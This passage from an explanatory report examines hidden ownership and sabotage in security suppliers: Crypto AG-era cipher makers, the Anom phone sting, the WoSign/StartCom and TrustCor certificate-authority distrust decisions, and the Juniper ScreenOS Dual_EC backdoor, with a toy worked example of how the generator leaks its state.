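The American telephone company AT&T bought Gretag's remaining cipher business in 1991. Crypto Museum concludes from the circumstances that the CIA arranged the purchase. The museum's accounts differ on whether Gretag's equipment for SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, went to AT&T or to Omnisec, but in both accounts the CIA gained control of it. In 1995 AT&T sold the business to a firm that two former NSA engineers had founded.

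The other company outside control was RanData, a small Australian maker. Crypto Museum's *RanData* reports that Australia came under pressure, presumably from the United States, not to allow exports of RanData's encryption device. Officials once stopped the founder at an airport as he was about to take one to Pakistan. In 1987 Crypto AG's chief executive signed a joint venture with RanData, but Crypto AG's secret owners made him cancel it because the Australian signals agency did not control RanData. Another Australian company took over RanData's product line in 1990. By the end of 1991, neither of the two companies outside control was still an independent maker.

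### The machines that a maker could not easily weaken

Egypt's move to the Austrian company Mils Electronic may have been a partial success, although it resembles the cases in which changing supplier failed. Mils specialised in one-time tape, in which the key is a random sequence as long as the message. Sender and receiver each have a copy on punched tape, and both destroy it after use. The machine only adds the key to the message, so it contains no algorithm to rig. An eavesdropper who knows everything about the machine still learns nothing about the text, provided the tape is random, secret and never reused.

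The tape could itself be a weak point if the supplier made it. But Crypto Museum's *Mils Electronic* reports, citing former employees, that customers always generated and distributed their own. Some governments did not trust a foreign random-number generator either, so they built their own and bought only the machine that punched the two copies. Customers therefore had to trust the supplier with less, which protected them better than looking for a more honest supplier.

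Crypto Museum considers it very unlikely that intelligence services compromised the tape systems. It suggests that control over Mils may have meant only that Mils refused to sell certain products to certain countries. The founder had made a similar bargain while his business was still in Germany. The authorities bought a fixed number of machines each year, and he stopped looking for new foreign customers. But Mils also sold machines that used algorithms, and those were easier to weaken. Whether Egypt's messages became safe after it switched suppliers therefore depends on which machines it bought.

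Turkey's diplomats used French machines with one-time tape, but they ran the key tapes in a loop, starting each new round a few steps further along. Reusing the key made their messages readable to both Western and Eastern intelligence services. In the 1980s Turkey approached several suppliers for a replacement, and the episode shows how the agencies responded when a customer shopped around.

### Two owners and many readers

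Turkey first approached Crypto AG. The United States wanted to sell Turkey rigged machines, but Germany objected. The disagreement prevented the Americans from using the company as they wished, which fits Widman's view that two owners kept each other honest. The Americans went to Philips instead. Jacobs reports that they made the request through the Dutch authority for communications security, and that Philips built a weakened version of Aroflex for Turkey. It looked like the secure NATO machine. Turkey had already rejected the commercial version, according to Crypto Museum, probably because it suspected a weakness.

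As a result, the Americans could keep reading Turkish diplomatic messages, but the Germans could not. Joint ownership had limited what one partner could do through Crypto AG, but it gave the other no veto over the rest of the market. The Dutch authority even kept the project secret from the Dutch codebreakers, who had to answer awkward questions from their European partners about the unfamiliar messages from Turkey.

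Those partners belonged to Maximator, an alliance that Denmark, Sweden and Germany began in 1976 to share the cost of intercepting satellite communications. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. According to Jacobs, members shared intercepted messages within the group and exchanged details of cipher algorithms in pairs. Germany contributed the designs of Crypto AG's weakened machines. Each country then had to work out its own method of breaking them, partly so that no partner could feed it invented messages.

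Many other services came to exploit the weakness that two services had inserted. A BND document names Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that acquired the ability to read the machines' traffic. During the Falklands War, a Dutch specialist explained to the British how Argentina's machines worked, and the British developed the attack themselves. Exchanges within Maximator took the same form. The Dutch service claims to have deciphered messages from almost 75 countries.

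Belgium, a NATO member outside the Maximator alliance, weakened its own security by replacing its secure Aroflex machines with the weakened commercial version for diplomatic messages. Jacobs attributes part of the problem to poor technical judgement. The case also shows that buyers could learn little from a maker's reputation, since the same company supplied both the strong machine and the weak one.

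### Why one adversary could compromise a whole industry

Western services could influence companies across the cipher-machine market because there were few makers, nearly all of them needed export licences, and the governments that granted the licences also ran the codebreaking agencies. A service could buy one firm, place an engineer in another and offer a third help with its designs. Where none of this worked, it could discourage customers or wait for the owner to sell. It could also take a good product off the market. The NSA paid Philips tens of millions of dollars to hand over the rights to a strong pocket encryptor, along with the remaining stock, and to sell a version with an algorithm supplied by the NSA.

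With targeting of this kind, the usual calculation for two suppliers understates the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a powerful adversary goes after an industry, that it then succeeds against each company about 90% of the time, as the list suggests, and that there is no other threat. Each company then has a 9% chance of being compromised. A buyer who treats two companies as independent will multiply 9% by 9% and put the chance that both are compromised at about 0.8%. The correct figure is about 8%, because the decision to attack the industry affects both companies at once, so adding a second supplier reduces the risk only from 9% to about 8%.

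The 10% figure is only an illustration. The cipher industry was also unusually easy to target, because the main adversaries of many makers were their own governments or those governments' close allies. A foreign service with no power over licences would have had to rely more on recruitment and theft, and would probably have reached fewer companies. The case is strongest as evidence about suppliers that depend on the same few governments.

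Anom, an encrypted-phone service for criminals, involved a different kind of market pressure. In 2018 American authorities broke up Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. A former distributor of such phones was developing a new one, Anom, and offered it to the FBI in return for a possible lighter sentence. The FBI covertly ran the service until June 2021. Anom's software secretly attached a master key to each message so investigators could decrypt it.

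The FBI did not control Anom's competitors, but police could shut them down. After police acted against a large rival, Sky Global, in March 2021, Anom grew from about 3,000 active users to about 9,000, according to American prosecutors. By the time the FBI revealed the operation that June, it had collected about 27 million messages from more than 12,000 devices. Many of the users had taken the sensible precaution of leaving a service they no longer trusted.

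## Certificate authorities with concealed owners: WoSign, StartCom and TrustCor

A government that bought cipher machines could rarely find out who controlled the maker or what it sold to other customers. Browser makers know more about the certificate authorities (CAs) they supervise. Most website certificates are public, so anyone can study them for signs of how and when a CA made them, and many countries keep public company registers. Investigators used both sources to expose hidden ties at WoSign and StartCom in 2016. In 2022, researchers used company and domain-name records to connect a third CA, TrustCor, to a spyware maker.

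### How WoSign came to own StartCom

WoSign was a Chinese CA run by Richard Wang. StartCom was an Israeli CA, usually represented in public by its founder, Eddy Nigg. On 5 August 2015 a company called StartCom CA Ltd appeared in Hong Kong's register, and on 21 August another company with the same name appeared in Britain's. Around 1 November, StartCom's 15 shareholders transferred all their shares to the British company, and Wang became the Israeli company's only director. Gervase Markham (2016), in *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom*, traced the chain for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser:

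| Company | Country | Owner of all its shares | Directors in September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start Commercial Ltd (StartCom) | Israel | StartCom CA Ltd, UK | Richard Wang |
| StartCom CA Ltd | United Kingdom | StartCom CA Ltd, Hong Kong | Richard Wang and Iñigo Barreira |
| StartCom CA Ltd | Hong Kong | WoSign CA Limited | Richard Wang |

Barreira had joined the British company's board only the month before. The British filing named StartCom CA Ltd as the owner of StartCom CA Ltd, which looked circular unless the reader knew about the company in Hong Kong.

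WoSign used ordinary registered shares, not the bearer shares that had concealed Crypto AG's owners, so Markham needed only the filings and, in some countries, a small fee. The purchase was legal, but Mozilla's rules required a CA to report any change in its ownership or control, and neither company had reported the purchase.

### Denials and double votes

In February 2016, less than four months after the transfer, Mozilla asked the companies about their relationship and drew their attention to the rule. Wang replied that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. The next day he described the British company as one of StartCom's shareholders, although it held every share. Nigg wrote that StartCom "operates as usual in Israel" and had a long-standing business relationship with WoSign. When a former employee tried to make the purchase more widely known, StartCom threatened legal action.

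Markham published his findings on 9 September 2016. Within half an hour, Wang replied that WoSign's purchase of StartCom was not finished and that an announcement would follow. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed that, as far as the Israeli authorities were concerned, the sale had been complete since 1 November 2015. On 19 September WoSign announced an "equity investment" in StartCom but did not make clear that it owned the whole company.

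Both companies also belonged to the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on common rules. The forum allows affiliated companies only one vote, so Symantec, Verisign and Thawte shared one because they had the same owner. WoSign and StartCom each voted on seven ballots after the sale. Their votes never decided the outcome, but they also supplied both endorsements for one of the ballots, so its two seemingly independent endorsers had the same owner.

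### The evidence in the certificates

The registers proved ownership, but WoSign still said the two businesses operated separately. Mozilla's full investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, tested that claim against the certificates the companies had issued.

Part of the evidence concerned SHA-1, an old hash function. A CA signs a certificate by reducing it to a short fingerprint and signing the fingerprint. If an attacker can construct two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one also works for the forged one. SHA-1 had become too weak to rule this out, so the industry banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate, but the CA chooses that date, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the day of signing. A CA could therefore keep issuing SHA-1 certificates that browsers would accept,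 and hide the violation from its auditors, by putting a December 2015 date on certificates made in 2016.

Mozilla found 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. Nearly all of WoSign's other certificates of this type were dated during office hours on Chinese working days, with a dip at lunch, so staff apparently approved them by hand. The times on the 62 were scattered across all 24 hours of the day.

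Six of them also contained timestamps from public certificate logs. The log sets this timestamp, and the CA must obtain it before signing the finished certificate. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. One was from 18 January 2016, so WoSign could not have signed that certificate earlier. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of the same class with timestamps, and the gap was 51 hours or less in all the others. Only three of the six prove that WoSign broke the ban, because the other three have timestamps from 31 December, the last day SHA-1 was allowed.

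StartCom's certificates had begun to resemble WoSign's. On 18 December 2015, about six weeks after the sale, StartCom closed its website for a system upgrade and reopened it on 22 December. From then on, its certificates had long serial numbers that, like WoSign's, always began with a digit from 1 to 6 when written in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits from 0 to F. WoSign gave Mozilla the code that it said produced its numbers, but that code would have made all fifteen digits from 1 to F equally common as the first digit. With that code, a single serial number would begin with 1 to 6 by chance 6 times in 15, but twenty in a row would do so only about once in 90 million. Mozilla never learned what caused the pattern, but could still recognise from it that both companies were using the same system.

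StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. While its website was closed, StartCom issued three certificates in WoSign's name for the address of Wang's personal blog. In July 2016 a researcher changed one setting in a request to StartCom's automated service and received two WoSign certificates, both using SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015.

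Another customer's certificates linked the ownership to the backdating. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had an SHA-1 certificate from a different CA that expired on 7 June 2016. Payment companies often had old equipment that could not use newer certificates, and browser makers had set up a public process for granting exceptions, which Tyro did not use. On 8 June a StartCom SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in the public logs, dated 20 December 2015. If the date was genuine, Tyro had bought the certificate six months early from StartCom, a CA it had never used before, on a day when StartCom was closed. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated the certificate using WoSign's system.

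Several of these traces could have had innocent explanations. StartCom might have rented WoSign's software, for instance, and an owner can let a subsidiary run itself. But the ownership chain led to Wang's company, Wang was StartCom's only director, and StartCom was now issuing certificates the way WoSign did. Mozilla concluded that the companies shared so much ownership, infrastructure and control that it could reasonably treat them alike.

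WoSign at first admitted that eight of the certificates were improper and blamed delays and a software bug for six of them. In November the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body for CAs, reported that WoSign had admitted backdating 64 certificates.

### The loss of trust in October 2016

The public investigation began after GitHub's security team told Google on 17 August that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without GitHub's authorisation (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). A serious flaw in WoSign's system let applicants who had proved control of one website add any other before submitting the order. WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, had missed several of the company's problems.

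On 24 October, Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that it would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October and stop accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong. Google announced the same cut-off for Chrome a week later. The cut-off relied on certificate dates, which the two companies had a record of falsifying, so both browser makers threatened immediate and complete removal if either company tried to get around it. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the complete removal of the companies' root certificates for January 2018.

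Before the decision, participants in Mozilla's forum debated which company they were judging. Sleevi (2016), in *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents*, wrote that StartCom could be viewed as an independent company, a subsidiary of WoSign, or a subsidiary of WoSign's parent, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360. He listed faults at both StartCom and Qihoo. Another participant, Stefan Paletta, warned that Mozilla would have few CAs left if it started examining their parent companies for questionable business practices.

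Under the narrower test Mozilla settled on, StartCom could reapply earlier than WoSign if it proved that WoSign had no control over its people or code (Wilson, 2016, *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*). Selling the shares would not have met this condition if WoSign's engineers and software had stayed.

The two companies were clearly separate in name only. This did less harm to web users than it would have done in a threshold scheme, because each company could already issue certificates without the other.

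### TrustCor and the maker of tracking code

In November 2022 Joel Reardon, a University of Calgary professor who studies mobile phone privacy, raised concerns about TrustCor on Mozilla's forum. He and his colleagues had earlier found spyware in a code package that developers were adding to their Android apps. The package came from Measurement Systems, a company registered in Panama. Old registration records showed that the company's web address had belonged to Vostrom Holdings, which did business as Packet Forensics and sold interception equipment to authorities.

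Reardon looked up the other domains Vostrom had registered and found trustcor.co, which redirected to TrustCor's website. Like Measurement Systems, TrustCor was a Panamanian company. The two were registered within a month of each other and had identical officers, including a holding company called Frigate Bay. Soon after the press reported on the spyware, a Raymond Saulino filed papers in Wyoming as manager of a company also called Frigate Bay. A man with the same name had spoken to the press for Packet Forensics.

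A tie to Packet Forensics would have been especially worrying for a CA. According to TechTarget's *Mozilla, Microsoft drop Trustcor as root certificate authority*, a 2010 *Wired* article described Packet Forensics' equipment as using forged certificates to intercept private communications. A cooperative CA could supply certificates for such equipment that browsers would accept.

TrustCor also ran an encrypted email service called MsgSafe. Reardon's colleague Serge Egelman, of the University of California, Berkeley, found Measurement Systems' code in a test version of MsgSafe's Android app. It was the only copy of the code the researchers had seen that wasn't obfuscated. MsgSafe advertised end-to-end encryption, which should keep messages unreadable even to the provider, but Reardon found that the browser version encrypted message text only in transit, so MsgSafe's servers received it in readable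 form.

Reardon repeatedly allowed for innocent explanations, including coincidence and another person named Raymond Saulino. He found no evidence that TrustCor had issued a bad certificate, but he said he could check only the public logs, which cover website certificates. He knew of no comparable record for certificates that sign software or email.

IT Brew's *Mozilla Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) repeated the Washington Post's findings that TrustCor's postal address was a UPS Store in Toronto and that its website still listed among its leaders a man who had died months earlier. Google's staff noted on the forum that TrustCor's auditor audited no other publicly trusted CA. They also studied the website certificates TrustCor had issued and found no sign of misissuance.

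### TrustCor's defence and Mozilla's decision

Rachel McPherson, TrustCor's vice president for CA operations, replied that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had once shared a group of investors without the employees' knowledge. She said these investors were passive, except for one founder who had since died, and that their common holding companies had dissolved in 2021, before the accusations. She also wrote that an "exclusion agreement" had always kept shareholders away from the CA business. As for the tracking code, she said a contract developer had added it without permission to an app that TrustCor never fully released. According to TrustCor's own investigation, the developer had also set up a server that passed data on to an unknown destination, but he had no access to the CA's systems.

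One forum participant who had worked with TrustCor on network-security rules called its representative active and knowledgeable, and thought the company had handled its past incidents well. But the newsletter Feisty Duck wrote that people familiar with such cases could predict the result from TrustCor's rambling first reply.

Mozilla (2022) based its decision on facts that it believed TrustCor had not disputed. The two companies had shared officers until at least 2021. TrustCor's finance chief had signed an agreement with TrustCor on behalf of both holding companies that owned it. One manager ran both the CA and MsgSafe day to day, although McPherson had presented them as independent businesses. A developer hired by TrustCor had access to an undisguised version of the spyware and could change MsgSafe's code. Mozilla found it "unacceptable for a CA to be closely tied, through ownership and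 operation," to a distributor of malware.

The decision did not rest on the tie to Packet Forensics, which would have been the most alarming finding. Mozilla described some of the suggested links between companies as neither proved nor refuted, and said it had no evidence of misissued certificates.

Mozilla stopped trusting TrustCor certificates dated after 30 November 2022, about three weeks after Reardon's post. Microsoft set its cutoff at 1 November, which by McPherson's count affected more than 1,200 customers who had bought certificates that month. Google (2023) dates its own announcement to 15 December. By then, TrustCor and Measurement Systems had both been in Panama's register for about nine years, but apparently nobody responsible for supervising TrustCor had compared their records.

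### Should an undisclosed tie be enough?

McPherson argued that most businesses would come under suspicion if sharing an investor made two companies affiliates and the suspicion then spread to companies backed by their other investors. She also pointed out that browser makers trust CAs owned by governments and defence companies, including governments with poor human-rights records. TrustCor later called the decision a "disturbing shift" in how browser makers treat CAs. The same concern arose in March 2023, when Mozilla consulted on *Root Inclusion Considerations* (2023), a draft list of factors for judging applicants. Jeremy Rowley, a participant, called the approach dangerous and asked how it would apply to CAs that refused to serve Russian or other government bodies.

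Browser makers, however, have good reason not to wait for proof. A CA working with an intelligence service might issue one false certificate for one target, which would be discovered only if someone noticed it. Without a public log, an investigator has little to examine. By the time proof appears, someone may already have read the target's messages. Google therefore put the burden of proof on TrustCor and found that the discussion had not shown why trust should continue.

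Mozilla weighed the risk against the benefit to its users. TrustCor relied heavily on MsgSafe, the product with the tracking code and the misleading encryption claims, to argue for its value, so removing TrustCor would do users little harm. A large CA with the same ties would have been much harder to remove, because many websites would have needed new certificates. Mozilla had announced in advance that it would phase TrustCor out if the concerns proved justified, and would do so faster if it found misuse, so evidence of abuse would mainly have changed the timing.

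The comparison with state-owned CAs is a fair challenge, but a browser maker can take government ownership into account and watch a CA more closely only if it knows who the owner is. Still, neither case shows browser makers ending trust over a hidden tie alone. WoSign had also backdated certificates and lied about the purchase, and TrustCor had put spyware in one of its own products. A concealed tie to a likely adversary seems enough reason to withhold trust from a company whose abuse would be hard to detect and impossible to reverse, provided the rule requiring disclosure is clear beforehand. It is doubtful that the rule was clear in TrustCor's case, since Reardon himself didn't know whether CAs had to disclose such links.

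### What the rules now require, and what they can miss

Mozilla's current policy, version 3.1, took effect on 1 July 2026. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* summarises section 8.1 as setting out what a CA must report and comply with when its ownership or control changes, or when someone else takes custody or control of the private key behind a trusted root certificate. Covering keys matters because a company can hand over the power to issue certificates without selling any shares. During drafting, Mozilla's *MRSP 3.1* proposed making repeated failure to provide required notifications a ground for removal. Browser makers also share reporting rules through the Common CA Database, whose operator, CCADB, issued version 2.1 of those rules in March 2026. Each browser maker may add stricter requirements.

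From July 2027 Mozilla will also require CAs that serve websites to obtain a more detailed audit report each year. It must describe the CA's systems, their boundaries and their interactions with third parties, and explain how the auditor tested the controls. Such a report from a competent auditor might have revealed StartCom's move to WoSign's infrastructure. CAs must give the report to Mozilla on request but need not publish it, so the outside researchers who helped uncover both cases may never see it.

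Rules about ownership still depend heavily on the CA's honesty. WoSign broke an existing disclosure rule, and its executives denied the sale when Mozilla asked them directly. Requiring CAs to report changes in ownership also does little to expose owners who were there from the start, as TrustCor's original investors were.

Registers can help to catch a false answer, but the directors and legal shareholders they list may be acting for someone else. McPherson observed, as a defence, that some American states let people register a company without proving who they are. For the same reason, a clean register entry does not prove independence. Registers also do not show a planted engineer, like the one in Timmann's cipher-machine firm, or an outside intruder, like the one who broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011.

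## Juniper and Dual_EC: a sabotaged component that a second party took over

A company with no hidden owners can still unknowingly sell products that contain a backdoor. On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices as firewalls and for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. Intruders had altered ScreenOS more than three years earlier in a way that could let them read the VPN traffic.

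The intruders hardly had to write any code, because ScreenOS already contained Dual_EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Dual_EC is safe only if nobody knows a particular secret number. The intruders replaced one of its constants with their own, presumably chosen so that they knew that number. Everything else the attack needed had been in Juniper's software since 2008.

### How one output gives away the next state

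Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A device usually makes them with a generator that keeps a secret number, its state s. At each step, the generator uses s to compute an output and then a new state that replaces s. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

Dual_EC uses two public constants, P and Q, for these two computations. The real generator works on an elliptic curve, but arithmetic modulo 23 shows the same weakness. In this toy version the output is Q^s and the next state is P^s. Suppose that Q = 5, P = 10 and s = 4:

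- The output is 5^4 = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4. (That this equals the state is a coincidence.)
- The next state is 10^4 = 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 18.

The device outputs the 4 and keeps the 18 secret. But whoever picked the constants may have started with Q = 5 and computed P as 5^3 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. That person knows d = 3, the power that turns Q into P, and can raise the output to the same power to get 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18, the secret next state. This works for any state, because (Q^s)^d equals (Q^d)^s, which is P^s. From 18 the attacker can compute the next output, 6, and every output after it.

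Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which takes three attempts with numbers this small. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers have long assumed to be infeasible at realistic sizes on well-chosen elliptic curves.

On a curve, P and Q are points. Mathematicians write the operation that combines points as addition, so powers become multiples and the secret d satisfies P = dQ. The output comes from the point sQ, and the next state comes from sP. ScreenOS used a standard curve called P-256, on which each point has two 32-byte coordinates. Dual_EC drops two bytes from the first coordinate of sQ and outputs the other 30.

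An attacker who knows d therefore has to guess only two bytes, which leaves 65,536 (2^16) candidates. About half do not correspond to any point on the curve. The attacker multiplies each remaining point by d to get a possible next state, then checks whether that state would produce the bytes the device sent next. ScreenOS made this easy by producing random numbers in 32-byte blocks, with 30 bytes from one point and two from the next. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues note in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that this test rarely leaves more than three candidates.

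NIST published the generator in a standard in 2006, with a recommended value of Q. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the weakness in 2007, and Juniper added Dual_EC to ScreenOS in 2008.

### Five changes in one release

Juniper had two safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the recommended one, and it meant to use Dual_EC only to supply starting values for an older generator, X9.31, whose output the device would use. The second safeguard should have stopped even someone who knew d, because the attack requires Dual_EC's raw output.

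It never worked. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, took apart dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found five relevant changes between version 6.1 and version 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008:

| Part of ScreenOS | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's starting values | Unpredictable data from the system | Dual_EC with Juniper's Q | Adds a generator that anyone who knows d can predict |
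| How often X9.31 gets new starting values | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Triggers the error below every time |
| X9.31's loop counter and output storage | Separate | Shared with the routine that supplies starting values | Skips X9.31 and releases raw Dual_EC output |
| Random number sent at the start of a connection | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Reveals enough to recover the state |
| When the device makes that number | On demand | In advance, in a queue | Often makes one recorded connection enough |

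The error in the third row is easy to miss. X9.31 was supposed to fill a 32-byte store eight bytes at a time, in a loop that ended once a counter tracking its progress passed 31. But the routine that fetched starting values from Dual_EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop ended before X9.31 produced any bytes. That routine had also put Dual_EC's output in the same store, and the device used those 32 bytes as its random numbers. Several experienced researchers knew that the code probably contained a bug but missed this one until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out on Twitter.

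The last two changes affected what an eavesdropper could see. When two VPN devices connect, each sends the other a nonce, a single-use random number, usually unencrypted. Each also picks a secret number, which the two use to derive their encryption keys. In ScreenOS 6.2 both numbers came from Dual_EC, so an eavesdropper who knew d could recover the generator's state from the nonce, predict the secret number and decrypt the connection. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes to guess, or 2^96 candidates, far too many to try. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that the attack needs at least about 26 visible bytes to be practical, and they know of no cryptographic advantage in nonces longer than 20 bytes.

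An attacker can run the generator forward from a known state but not backward, so a connection's nonce exposes its secret number only if the device generated the nonce first. ScreenOS usually did, because it kept a queue of each and refilled the nonce queue first. In a simple configuration, the first four outputs after a restart became nonces and the next two became secret numbers. The first connection then used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so an attacker could recover its key from its own nonce. Without the nonce queue, the attacker would have needed to watch earlier connections to the same device.

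As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all five changes. The first four were each essential to the attack. A shared counter is a common programming mistake, and generating numbers in advance speeds up connections, so each change looks less suspicious by itself than the five do together. But nobody can tell from the software alone whether one person planned the combination.

### Why anyone used Dual_EC

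Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes Juniper's choice of Dual_EC to the US Defense Department, the NSA's parent organisation and a major Juniper customer. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed, said the department made Dual_EC a condition for some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew that Dual_EC was slow and was suspected of containing a backdoor. The same standard contained three other generators without these problems. Some of the engineers were worried, but NIST had approved Dual_EC and the company wanted to keep its customer.

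In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had also paid RSA Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in one of RSA's products. The default mattered because other companies built RSA's software into their own products, and many developers never change default settings. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely Compromised By The NSA* (2014) describes how many researchers withdrew from RSA's annual conference in response.

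Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual_EC in some of their software but did not make it the default. The developers of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by millions of websites, added it at the request of a sponsor they did not name. Steve Marquess, a project manager at OpenSSL, later wrote that he "didn't think anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it."

### The intruders replace Q

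According to Bloomberg, intruders stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper detected the theft and thought it was an attempt to steal trade secrets. Soon after, the intruders returned, reached the server where Juniper prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed Q. Juniper sent the first altered versions to customers in August and September 2012.

ScreenOS had a self-test that ran Dual_EC on a fixed input and compared the output with a stored answer. Changing Q changes the output, so the intruders also replaced the stored answer. Once a device was updated, anyone who knew d for Juniper's original Q could no longer decrypt its traffic, but the intruders presumably could.

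Someone also added a secret password, disguised as debugging code, that gave anyone who logged in with it full control of a device. Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version of the software from April 2013, but Bloomberg dates its insertion to 2014. The earlier date fits the released software better, although the researchers warn that Juniper's file dates and release notes don't match exactly.

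In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, evidently Dual_EC. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC. In October Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used its own constants and passed Dual_EC's output through X9.31. By then ScreenOS had contained the intruders' value for the constant Q for more than a year, and X9.31 had not run in the default configuration since 2008.

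Juniper said it found the tampering during an internal code review. Its first repair, in December 2015, put the original Q back but left Dual_EC and the faulty loop in place. If anyone knew d for the original Q, the repair restored their access. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual_EC until after the press had reported the researchers' findings.

The day after the announcement, Fortune (2015) reported that Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since an eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the device, and Juniper warned that customers could not detect such an attack. No victim other than Juniper had come forward by the time of Bloomberg's 2021 investigation.

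### A test on a real device

The researchers could not try the attack on real customers' traffic because they did not know d for either Q. Instead, they bought a Juniper SSG 550M, generated their own Q with a known d, and put it into a copy of ScreenOS along with a matching self-test answer and checksum. They then set up three VPN connections that differed in the version of the connection protocol, IKE, or in how each side proved its identity. They decrypted each connection using only the packets recorded from it.

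Some configurations of the older protocol, IKEv1, would have resisted the attack. One encrypts the nonces, which stops the attack. Another derives the keys partly from a password that both sides already share, so the attacker has to guess that too, although many companies choose weak ones. Upgrading to the newer protocol, IKEv2, would have made eavesdropping easier because its traffic keys do not depend on the shared password.

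### Three checks that missed it

Three checks should have protected Juniper's customers: NIST's review of the standard, Juniper's own safeguard, and certification by an accredited laboratory.

NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Physics World reports an admission that the reviewers had asked whether the algorithm did have a backdoor, when they should have asked whether it could have one. It clearly could, but the reviewers had no way to tell whether it did, because a Q chosen at random looks the same as one chosen with a known d.

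Juniper's safeguard, X9.31, was a sensible design that failed because of the shared counter. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS under the federal standards for cryptographic products could have caught the failure, but it certified the software as using X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Testing the output would not have helped, since raw Dual_EC output looks random to anyone who does not know d. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead have traced where each random number came from, or checked which parts of the code ever ran.

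The three checks were not fully independent. NIST had relied on the NSA, and Juniper accepted Dual_EC partly because NIST had approved it. The laboratory's task was to compare ScreenOS with federal standards, so it had little reason to question an algorithm that those standards allowed. One mistaken judgement about Dual_EC therefore passed through all three organisations. The laboratory also failed to test the only new obstacle that Juniper added.

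Juniper had further chances to discover the compromise when it investigated the 2012 break-in and another in 2014. It reported both incidents to the FBI and the Defense Department but played down their importance because it believed the intruders wanted only its intellectual property. Bloomberg reports that the investigators did not realise the two incidents were connected.

### Who chose each Q, and who knew its secret

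Three different values of Q are easy to confuse:

| Value of Q | Who chose it | Who might know d |
|---|---|---|
| The one NIST recommended | The NSA | The NSA, according to most outside experts |
| Juniper's own, from 2008 and again after the first repair | Juniper, by a method it has not disclosed | Unknown, and possibly nobody |
| The replacement, from 2012 to 2015 | The intruders | Presumably the intruders |

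The evidence against the NSA concerns the recommended value, which ScreenOS never used. It includes a leaked NSA memo that calls getting the algorithm into standards a "challenge in finesse." Richard George, an NSA cryptographer for 41 years, told Physics World that the agency had never tried to put a backdoor in a NIST algorithm. He said that P and Q came from the system the agency uses to generate random values for the government, and that nobody knows how the two are related. His account of how P and Q were made came from colleagues.

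An unexplained constant is not proof of sabotage. The NSA also supplied the seeds behind P-256 and related curves without saying where they came from, and some cryptographers distrusted them for decades. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced them to an ordinary random number function initialized from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rebuilt the method and confirmed the result, but could not explain why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds it produced. The origin of the seeds is now mostly explained, but nobody has produced a similar explanation for any of the three values of Q.

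Juniper could have removed the doubt about its own Q, for instance by deriving it from a published sentence with a hash function, so that it could not have chosen d first. It has never said how it generated Q. Checkoway and colleagues also wanted to know who had designed the 2008 changes and which organisations Juniper had consulted, but the company did not answer these questions, even after a congressional hearing.

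Three senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives tried again in 2020. Juniper replied that it had added Dual_EC at a customer's request, but did not name the customer or say whether it was a government agency. Everyone involved in the decision had since left the company, according to SecurityWeek. The lawmakers then wrote to the NSA. In 2018, the agency had told the staff of Senator Ron Wyden, one of the lawmakers, that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but it later said it could not find the document.

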